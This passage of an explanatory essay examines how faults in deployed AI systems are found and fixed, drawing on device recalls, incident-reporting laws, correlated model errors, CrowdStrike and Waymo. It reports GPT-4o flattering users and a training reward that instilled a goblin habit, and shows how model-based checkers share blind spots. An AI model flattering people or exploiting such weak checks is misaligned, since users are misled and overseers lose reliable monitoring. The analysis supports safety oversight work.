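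Clinical testing gives some help in judging whether early device recalls mainly reflect careful watching or faults missed before release. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8% of devices whose makers had reported running no clinical study, and for 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Cancer drugs showed the opposite pattern, with more warnings where the FDA had made companies look for problems. If early device recalls mainly reflected careful watching, the well-studied devices might be expected to have more of them. Their lower recall rate suggests that studies before release weeded out faults that patients would otherwise have encountered.

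The link is weaker in Ren and colleagues' full statistical model. Devices with no information about a study had 1.4 times the risk of recall, but the margin of error included no difference in risk. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

Companies had recalled 14 of 664 software-only devices (2.1%), compared with 29 of 239 devices (12.1%) that combined software with hardware. Makers of software-only devices can log everything and ship a correction overnight, so if logging led to quick discovery, these devices should have many prompt recalls. But the low recall rate doesn't clearly support either side. Software alone may be safer because it has no parts to break or overheat. Companies may also fix it with ordinary updates that they never label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count. Or the faults may be of a kind that nobody notices.

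The recorded causes of recalls don't settle the question either. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 42% of AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7% of recalls of all 510(k) devices. Most of the other devices contain little software, so a closer comparison is with recalls of software-related devices, where the share was 32%. The company was still investigating the cause in 23% of the AI recalls, compared with 9% of recalls of all devices.

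Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too soon. But large companies sell to more hospitals, and users have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device.

The evidence leans towards the pessimist's explanation of the early peak, mainly because of the missing studies. It provides almost no information about faults that have not led to a recall, which are the ones that matter for judging how well the system finds errors.

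### Why the FDA's reports miss AI faults

American medical device makers must send the FDA a report when they learn that a device may have caused a death or a serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. They usually have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and anyone may report voluntarily. The reports go into a database called MAUDE.

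Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's database of adverse event reports for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They say that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of these, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But in their breakdown by product type, the top four types accounted for 776 reports, or 82%, which would make AI reports no more concentrated than others. Still, two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 reports, and most AI devices seem to have had few or none.

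That doesn't mean the two products are dangerous. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and, as with drug reports, nobody can turn the numbers into a rate. Many of the glucose monitor's reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. The only two deaths on record were also linked to the monitor, but both reports indicated that the device was not to blame.

The reports are also often incomplete. None of the 943 said where the event happened, 32% lacked a date, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. These gaps make it hard to learn from the reports, because an AI system that works in one hospital can fail in another with different patients.

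The more basic problem is that a report describes one patient, while many AI faults are visible only across a group. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 turn out to have it. The device's estimates are far too high, but no single case can show this. Some patients would be healthy even if the 80% estimate were right, so a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no malfunction to report.

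The database also has no category for the ways in which an AI system typically goes bad:

- **Drift.** The link between the inputs and the right answer changes after release. For example, a hospital may take a triage tool developed for general patients and use it in intensive care.
- **A shift in patients.** A company trains a system on obese younger men, and clinics then use it on older men who aren't obese.
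- **Bias.** The system works well on average but worse for one group, as the health algorithm did.

Reporting also misses tools that are merely useless. If a triage program gives poor advice, the doctors may learn to ignore it and never file a report.

Recalls give some idea of how much the reports miss. Ren and colleagues looked for each of the 903 devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either. The researchers matched records by company and product name, so they may have missed some entries. But for about half of the recalls, an outsider watching both sources would apparently have seen no warning beforehand.

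Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use the device, along with a check of how the device performs for different groups. These updates would help the regulator see where to look for drift, though the proposal again depends on the manufacturer knowing what happened to patients.

### Pooling users' reports about chatbots

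Chatbots lack even a flawed database like this one. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, enough of them complained about the problem on social media for OpenAI to notice. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this success depended on luck. The problem was strange and funny enough to spread, but a duller one, such as slightly worse advice about pregnancy, would not have gone viral.

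They propose a permanent channel that works like the American vaccine reporting system:

1. Anyone affected by one particular AI system can report a bad experience with it. That includes relatives, patients and loan applicants as well as direct users.
2. An administrator pools the reports over time and looks for patterns, such as a cluster of similar complaints or a group of people who report harm unusually often.
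3. The administrator decides beforehand what pattern would lead to action, for instance a rollback or a warning to doctors.

Existing collections of AI incidents gather news stories about every kind of AI system, so researchers can use them to count events that make the news but not to tell whether one product's behaviour has changed.

Such a channel would help most by getting a larger share of victims to report, so that fewer people are harmed before the problem is detected. It would do little about harms that users enjoy or never recognize, although letting relatives report might catch some delusions that users cannot see.

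If the company ran the reporting system, it could match each report to the conversation and would know how many people use each version, but it would also decide how much proof it needs before acting. A government agency or a charity would be more independent, but without the company's usage figures it could not compare the number of reports with the number expected by coincidence, as officials did with RotaShield.

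Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), worry that if the law required companies to report every minor problem, a small regulator would be overwhelmed by poor reports. They note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. They would make reports mandatory only for a narrow set of severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. That is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it leaves slow and widespread harms to voluntary reporting, which in medicine misses most cases.

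### Which reporting duties are in force

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on severe events. In December 2026 the main rules for general AI in the European Union, California and New York are these:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Makers of the most powerful general models | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 |
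| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Makers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest cases | Due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
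| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

California's law is aimed at disasters, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that delayed thousands of cancer diagnoses, one patient at a time, would probably not count. The law does require the state to accept incident reports from the public as well as from companies.

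The European rules cover more ordinary failures, because a single death or case of serious harm to health, including mental health, can qualify under the code. A company could have to report a suicide or psychotic episode linked to a chatbot. But the code's deadlines start on the day the company learns that its model was involved. They can get known harms reported to a regulator sooner, but if the company never sees the hospital's records, the deadline may never start.

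## When everyone uses the same model

A hospital that treats someone harmed by a chatbot's advice usually sees one case. Doctors are more likely to find the cause if several patients have followed the same bad advice, and a model with a billion users can give that advice many times. But once nearly everyone uses the model, there are few non-users left to compare those patients with.

Suppose 10,000 doctors each have a different mistaken habit that harms one patient a year. No two cases are alike, so no pattern emerges. Now suppose a chatbot makes one mistake that harms 10,000 people a year. If victims report 5% of cases, ten matching reports arrive in about a week. Engineers can then ask the model the same question a thousand times and count the bad answers, which nobody can do with a doctor.

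This advantage depends on people recognizing the mistake and on the reports looking alike. Anthropic's 2025 misrouting fault was hard to trace partly because it produced many different bad answers.

### Losing the comparison group

Herbst linked DES to a rare cancer by comparing patients with healthy women whose mothers had not taken the drug. If every pregnant woman in Boston had taken it, his interviews would have revealed no link. He would still have known that the cancer was almost unheard of in women so young. But comparing with the past works badly for a common problem such as late cancer diagnosis, because screening, staffing and patients also change from year to year.

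A chatbot's effects are almost as hard to study when nearly everyone uses it as when everyone does. If 99% of people use it, a study needs about 25 times as many people as it would if 50% did, because the number needed is proportional to 1/(q × (1 − q)), where q is the share of users. The remaining 1% would also be an unusual group, perhaps very old or very distrustful of technology.

Researchers could instead compare people who use different chatbots, but only if the chatbots make different mistakes.

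### How alike different models are

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of the idea to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the firms make the same mistakes.

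*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% of the time on the first and a third of the time on the second, where each question had three wrong options.

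Models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents in financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Buying from several suppliers may therefore give less protection as models improve.

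Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those rejections are correct, since good recruiters would all turn down an unqualified applicant too. But if the models all underrate a good applicant, no firm hires that person or finds out that they would have done well.

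### Three checkers

AI companies use models to check other models, as OpenAI does when one model grades another's replies. Suppose a company runs three checkers, and each misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If they are identical, all three miss the same 10%. On a service that makes 100,000 errors a day, 100 would get past the independent checkers and 10,000 past the identical ones.

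Real checkers share some of their errors, but not all. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, judge which of two answers was better in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail on the same cases.

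If the company's three checkers were that similar, any two of them would both miss about 6% of errors (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9). The share that all three miss would be between about 2% and 6%. The minimum is about 2% because the second and third checkers would each miss six of the ten percentage points that the first misses, so they would overlap on at least two.

| Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors | Missed by all three |
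|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| As alike as the three models tested by Hossain and colleagues | 2–6% |
| Identical | 10% |

Statisticians express the same loss as an effective number of votes. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which comes to 1.4 for these three models. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon adds little.

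Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth only 2.2 independent ones, and a panel with that correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6, however large it was. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges, so a company would be mistaken to treat agreement among its checkers as near-proof.

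Some of these errors are only disagreements with the human majority about an ambiguous sentence. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the model panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the models. That comparison favours people, because the majority's answer was counted as correct, so people could never all be wrong together.

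People who work separately can make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a recent study of programs written by twelve models, in which a majority vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently.

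### Choosing a different kind of checker

A company can look for checkers that make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker, freely downloadable models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The weaker models made different errors, but they also made more of them. The larger panel's majority was right in 91.5% of cases, up from 90%, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

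Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from how models write. They used a file-compression program to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the compressed size can be used to measure how alike two models' writing is. They adjusted the measure to reflect the order of the characters and not just how often each appeared.

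They then compared all 703 pairs of models on ten other tests, including mathematics and general knowledge. On all ten, pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers, after the researchers adjusted for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. On a score where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Similarity of meaning alone did not predict shared failure.

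This check is easy to run because it needs no answer key and no access to a model's internals. But the link is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216, and it was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten individual tests. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

### An objection to the measurements

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects to research of this kind, including the 2025 study of correlated errors, which Nikhil Garg also worked on. It argues that "too much" agreement means nothing until someone says how much agreement to expect. The 2025 study treated every wrong option as equally tempting. But two students who never meet will both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so their marks will agree without any copying.

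Jo and colleagues re-analysed the data from the two leaderboards and added an estimate of each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On this reading, the models fail together mainly because some questions are hard.

Their second experiment suggests another reading. The difficulty estimates came from the models' own results, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. To show this, the team trained 57 simple programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When the team analysed only the 40 programs of one type, their errors seemed unrelated, and the similarity became visible only when the team added other types. OpenAI's models also seemed unrelated until the analysis included other companies' models. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure where it is most complete,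 just as nobody can measure a drug's effect when everyone takes it. Jo and colleagues also proved that a baseline with enough adjustable parts can account for any pattern of agreement.

Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment, using the weaker models to estimate how hard each case was. The correlation among leading models barely changed on the set of cases described above, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another set. But a case that is hard for a leading model may not be hard for a weak one, so the adjustment does not settle the dispute.

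The same number of errors gets past a company's checkers under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which is right. If the missed errors are hard to catch, the company needs a better checker or a human expert. If they come from shared training, a checker with different training might catch them.

### Do people pick up the models' mistakes?

Human judgment can still supply some independence, as long as people don't copy the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research had typically found among human forecasters.

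The 0.77 correlation exaggerates the similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no source of information.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. He compared the website's combined human forecast just before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but nearly all of that movement was towards the truth. After he allowed for this, people had moved about 2% of the way towards the models, with a margin of error from 3% away to 7% towards.

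The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also covered a period when ChatGPT had been public for only about two months. The forecasters were more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The study therefore gives almost no information about ordinary users in 2026.

Spiro also compared human and model biases by topic. Before ChatGPT, people tended to be wrong on the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87), but the resemblance disappeared afterwards. He suggests that the models had learned people's existing biases from their writing, though five topics are too few to prove much. If he is right, human reviewers may share some of the models' blind spots even if they have never used a model.

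### Trial and error needs separate trials

The argument for learning from release resembles one the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made decades earlier. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) defended his claim that refusing all risk is the greatest risk of all. He thought his opponents wanted to ban new technology until someone could guarantee its safety, an approach he called trial without error.

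Wildavsky objected that the list of possible harms is endless, so nobody can rule them all out. Early versions of anything are unreliable, and people remove the faults through use, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Precautions also use up money that society will need when something unexpected goes wrong. He therefore preferred to rely mainly on resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, and less on anticipation, the effort to prevent harms. *Anticipation versus Resilience* accepts that anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what will go wrong, when and how badly, and then act on it. AI companies rarely know that much about a failure before it happens.

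But Wildavsky thought resilience depends on variety, so he wanted a country to use several sources of energy and be able to switch between them. He argued that nuclear power should be given a trial, but said he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the industry. He preferred to "diversify rather than unify risks".

Wildavsky developed the condition in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, quotes passages in which Wildavsky recommends decentralized, fast-moving trials and sampling the unknown "in small doses". He also says that a backup protects a system only if it fails independently of the part it replaces.

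Releasing a chatbot to everyone allows frequent trials, and a staged rollout can make each one small, but the trials are hardly separate. Each version replaces the last for nearly all users, so the trials run one after another instead of side by side. Rival companies do run trials in parallel, but their models share many errors. When a new model fails, a company usually goes back to its previous one, which may have the same fault, as earlier versions of GPT-4o did with flattery.

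Wildavsky would probably still have preferred this to a ban, since people also learn from trials run one after another. But by his reasoning about nuclear power, there would be reason to limit a model that was about to dominate medicine or hiring.

Short, a sociologist, thought Wildavsky paid too little attention to who suffers from the errors and who benefits from the lessons. He also questioned whether companies' short-term interests lead them to the kind of trial and error that improves safety. He added that many hazards came to light through scientific study and careful monitoring, including government public health programmes, and not through use alone.

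### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, shows how far an identical error can spread before anyone withdraws it. CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects companies' computers and downloads new configuration files several times a day. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows computers crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

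By then it had reached 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate in TechTarget's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M devices*. That is about 109,000 a minute. The affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that ran airlines and hospitals. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), from the American cybersecurity nonprofit CIS, explains that computers checking for updates after 05:27 were safe, but those already affected needed manual repair. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

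The fault was very easy to notice. The computers all stopped working in the same way, while the other 99% of Windows machines kept running, which pointed to CrowdStrike's file rather than Windows. Even so, CrowdStrike reversed the file too late for millions of machines. If it had first sent the file to 1% of its customers and noticed the crashes just as quickly, about 85,000 computers would have failed. A faulty file whose damage was harder to notice could have spread at the same speed for weeks.

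One advantage a chatbot company has over CrowdStrike is that a rollback on its own servers reaches every user, so nobody has to repair machines by hand.

### Doctors shared mistakes too

Doctors make decisions separately, but they learn from the same textbooks, so their errors are correlated. In 1987 a patient with extra heartbeats could have received the same dangerous prescription from three cardiologists, because many believed that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden death. A second opinion was therefore less useful than patients probably assumed. The hormone theory behind DES misled doctors in much the same way.

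Doctors' practice still varied, which helped people find errors. In 1951 the Melbourne paediatrician Kate Campbell helped raise the suspicion about oxygen by comparing nurseries that gave premature babies different amounts. The United States did not approve thalidomide for sale in the 1950s and 1960s, so most American families escaped it. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, Wildavsky credited most improvements in medicine to trial and error, and warned that rules imposing a single "safest" practice would prevent it. If every clinic followed the same model's advice, the effect would be similar without a rule.

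Variety also slows correction. European doctors kept prescribing DES for years after the American warning, whereas a company can correct a model on the same day for every clinic that uses it.

A model that has learned from medical textbooks will probably repeat their mistakes, and if every clinic uses it, no clinic will be doing things differently to provide a comparison. A company can create one by keeping a random share of users on another model for several months. This could reveal a mistake only if the two models differed on it and someone recorded what happened to the patients.

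## Getting from a known error to a working fix

Even if a company keeps some users on another model and learns that its main one gives bad advice, it still has to get a working fix to its users. In medicine, that step can take years. Drugs launched after 1960 typically stayed on sale for three years after the first report against them, and most recalls of AI medical devices were still open when researchers last counted. Software companies can be much quicker when they only have to undo a change, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, but many errors don't come from a change that can be undone.

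### What has to happen first

Engineers start by trying to reproduce the fault, since they need to trigger it to test a fix. A language model picks its words partly at random, so by the rule of three an engineer may have to repeat a request about 3,000 times to see a fault that appears in 1 reply in 1,000. A complaint that includes the exact conversation makes this much faster, while a complaint that the model feels worse hardly helps.

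The next step is to find the cause. With ordinary program code, engineers can test the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, then keep halving the gap. This finds the faulty change among 64 in six tests. If two changes cause damage only in combination, however, the method identifies only the later one. It is also little help with behavior that a model has learned. A trained model is a file of billions of numbers, and engineers can't trace the error to a single wrong one. The cause lies in the training data or the reward signals, and properly checking a possible cause may require repeating part of the training.

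The company then has to choose a repair, and it may have to choose before it knows the cause:

| Repair | What the company does | Rough time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Useless if the earlier version has the same fault |
| Restriction | Keeps the product out of situations where it fails | Hours to a day | Users lose that part of the service |
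| Prompt patch | Adds an instruction to the text the model reads before every conversation | Hours to days | The habit stays in the model, and the instruction can do damage of its own |
| Retraining | Changes the data or the rewards and trains again | Weeks to months | Can introduce new faults |

Finally, someone has to check that the repair worked. If a fault affected 1 reply in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 replies without it before they can be fairly sure that the rate has fallen at all. A chatbot can produce that many in an afternoon. Checking an equally rare fault in how a driverless car responds to school buses would take much longer, because the car would have to meet about 30,000 of them.

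### OpenAI's goblins

One of the fullest public accounts of a repair concerns a harmless error. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins, mostly in metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time.

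GPT-5.4, in March 2026, brought a bigger rise in mentions of goblins, which both users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI checked where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose its personality, and one option, "Nerdy", was instructed to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions per response were almost 80 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

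The playful instruction explained part of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

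The model was also mentioning goblins to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that it had grown by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction. The model had picked up the habit in one setting and carried it into others. Developers often use a model's answers as examples in later training, which can make this worse, because a highly rewarded answer that mentions goblins could teach the next model to mention them too. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

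OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Staff noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added a prompt patch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the patch, which bans mentioning a list of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban.

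AI tools sped up the search, since Codex could compare far more answers than staff could read. OpenAI doesn't say how much time this saved, but says the investigation produced new tools for auditing models. Still, about four months passed between the first count and the discovery of the cause. Most of that time passed before the serious search began, while the fault looked too trivial to pursue, so faster tools didn't help.

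A harmful habit might well take longer to trace than this one, which OpenAI could measure by counting a word. A tendency to reassure people too readily about their symptoms has no equivalent word to count.

### When the next model is already in training

GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins because OpenAI was training new models faster than it was explaining the old ones. The same thing can happen with any learned fault. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, starts training each one three months before its release, and takes four months to find the cause of a fault:

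- The fault first appears in the model released in month 0.
- The models released in months 2, 4 and 6 all started training before the company knew the cause in month 4, so they can inherit it.
- The model released in month 8 is the first that the company can train without it.

Four models in a row have the fault. By the time the company understands the problem, rollback is a poor option because the last sound version is three releases old and users would lose the newer models' improvements. Finding the cause in two weeks would reduce the number of faulty models from four to two.

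Releasing less often would not protect users either. A company with one release a year would ship only one faulty model, but people would use it for twelve months instead of eight. An easier precaution is to keep a list of unexplained oddities and search the training data for them before training the next model. OpenAI had known about the goblins since November, and such a search might have kept many of them out of GPT-5.5.

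### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless cars are the best-recorded test of whether fixes work in the physical world. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Few companies are better placed to find and correct mistakes quickly, because Waymo owns all its cars and can update every one. Federal rules also require it to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

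American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), explains why some of its cars did not stay stopped. Waymo had designed them to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear its path.

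Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, 33 days after the release date and about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. In October, engineers saw that such cases were becoming more common and found the cause. Waymo sent out a fix in stages from 5 November, and all 3,067 cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. The formal recall followed in December, after all the cars had been fixed.

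Media reports also led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said its software updates dealt with the problem. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, the latest only days earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

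That incident had a different cause, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars in unclear situations, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, though nobody was hurt.

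The November update could not have prevented this failure. It stopped cars from prioritizing a clear path for the bus over staying still, but this car did stay still until a person gave it false information. The two failures look identical from the pavement. A company can fix the cause it found while another cause continues to produce the same harm.

The rest of the scene is more favourable to Waymo. Five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus had human drivers. Waymo can change its instructions to every remote assistant in a day, but there is no similar way to correct the five human drivers.

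In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the date when Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Whether this means the fix failed depends on the length of the periods before and after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and schools have been open for about eight months since. If the agency's count covers all of that time, and the rate of violations had not changed, about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only 51% did, the rate fell by roughly three-quarters. A larger fleet would also have produced more incidents.

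NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March. If so, the violations may have stopped, though this took at least two months after the recall fix. Citations also cover only the violations that someone caught.

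### The freeway recalls

Waymo's trouble on freeways is a clearer example of a failed fix. In April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo limited freeway driving there. On 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction around San Francisco, and Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day. The software had prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

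This was a restriction, the second repair in the table. It worked at once and didn't require anyone to understand the fault. Fixing the software took longer. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, 66 days after the first case in Phoenix, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall notice. Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

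On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them.

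Waymo filed two more recalls that month. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed lanes.

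Fixes for rare situations are hard to verify. Engineers can simulate a closed freeway or build one on a test track, but each real closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and trucks. The June software may have handled every closure Waymo thought to test.

### Fewer injuries and a failed fix

Over the same period, Waymo published figures that make its cars look very safe. It compared their crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers on similar streets. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, with 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020.

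Outside research also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurer-funded American institute, looked at about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The researchers sorted the crash reports themselves and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but there was none in Austin, where the sample was small.
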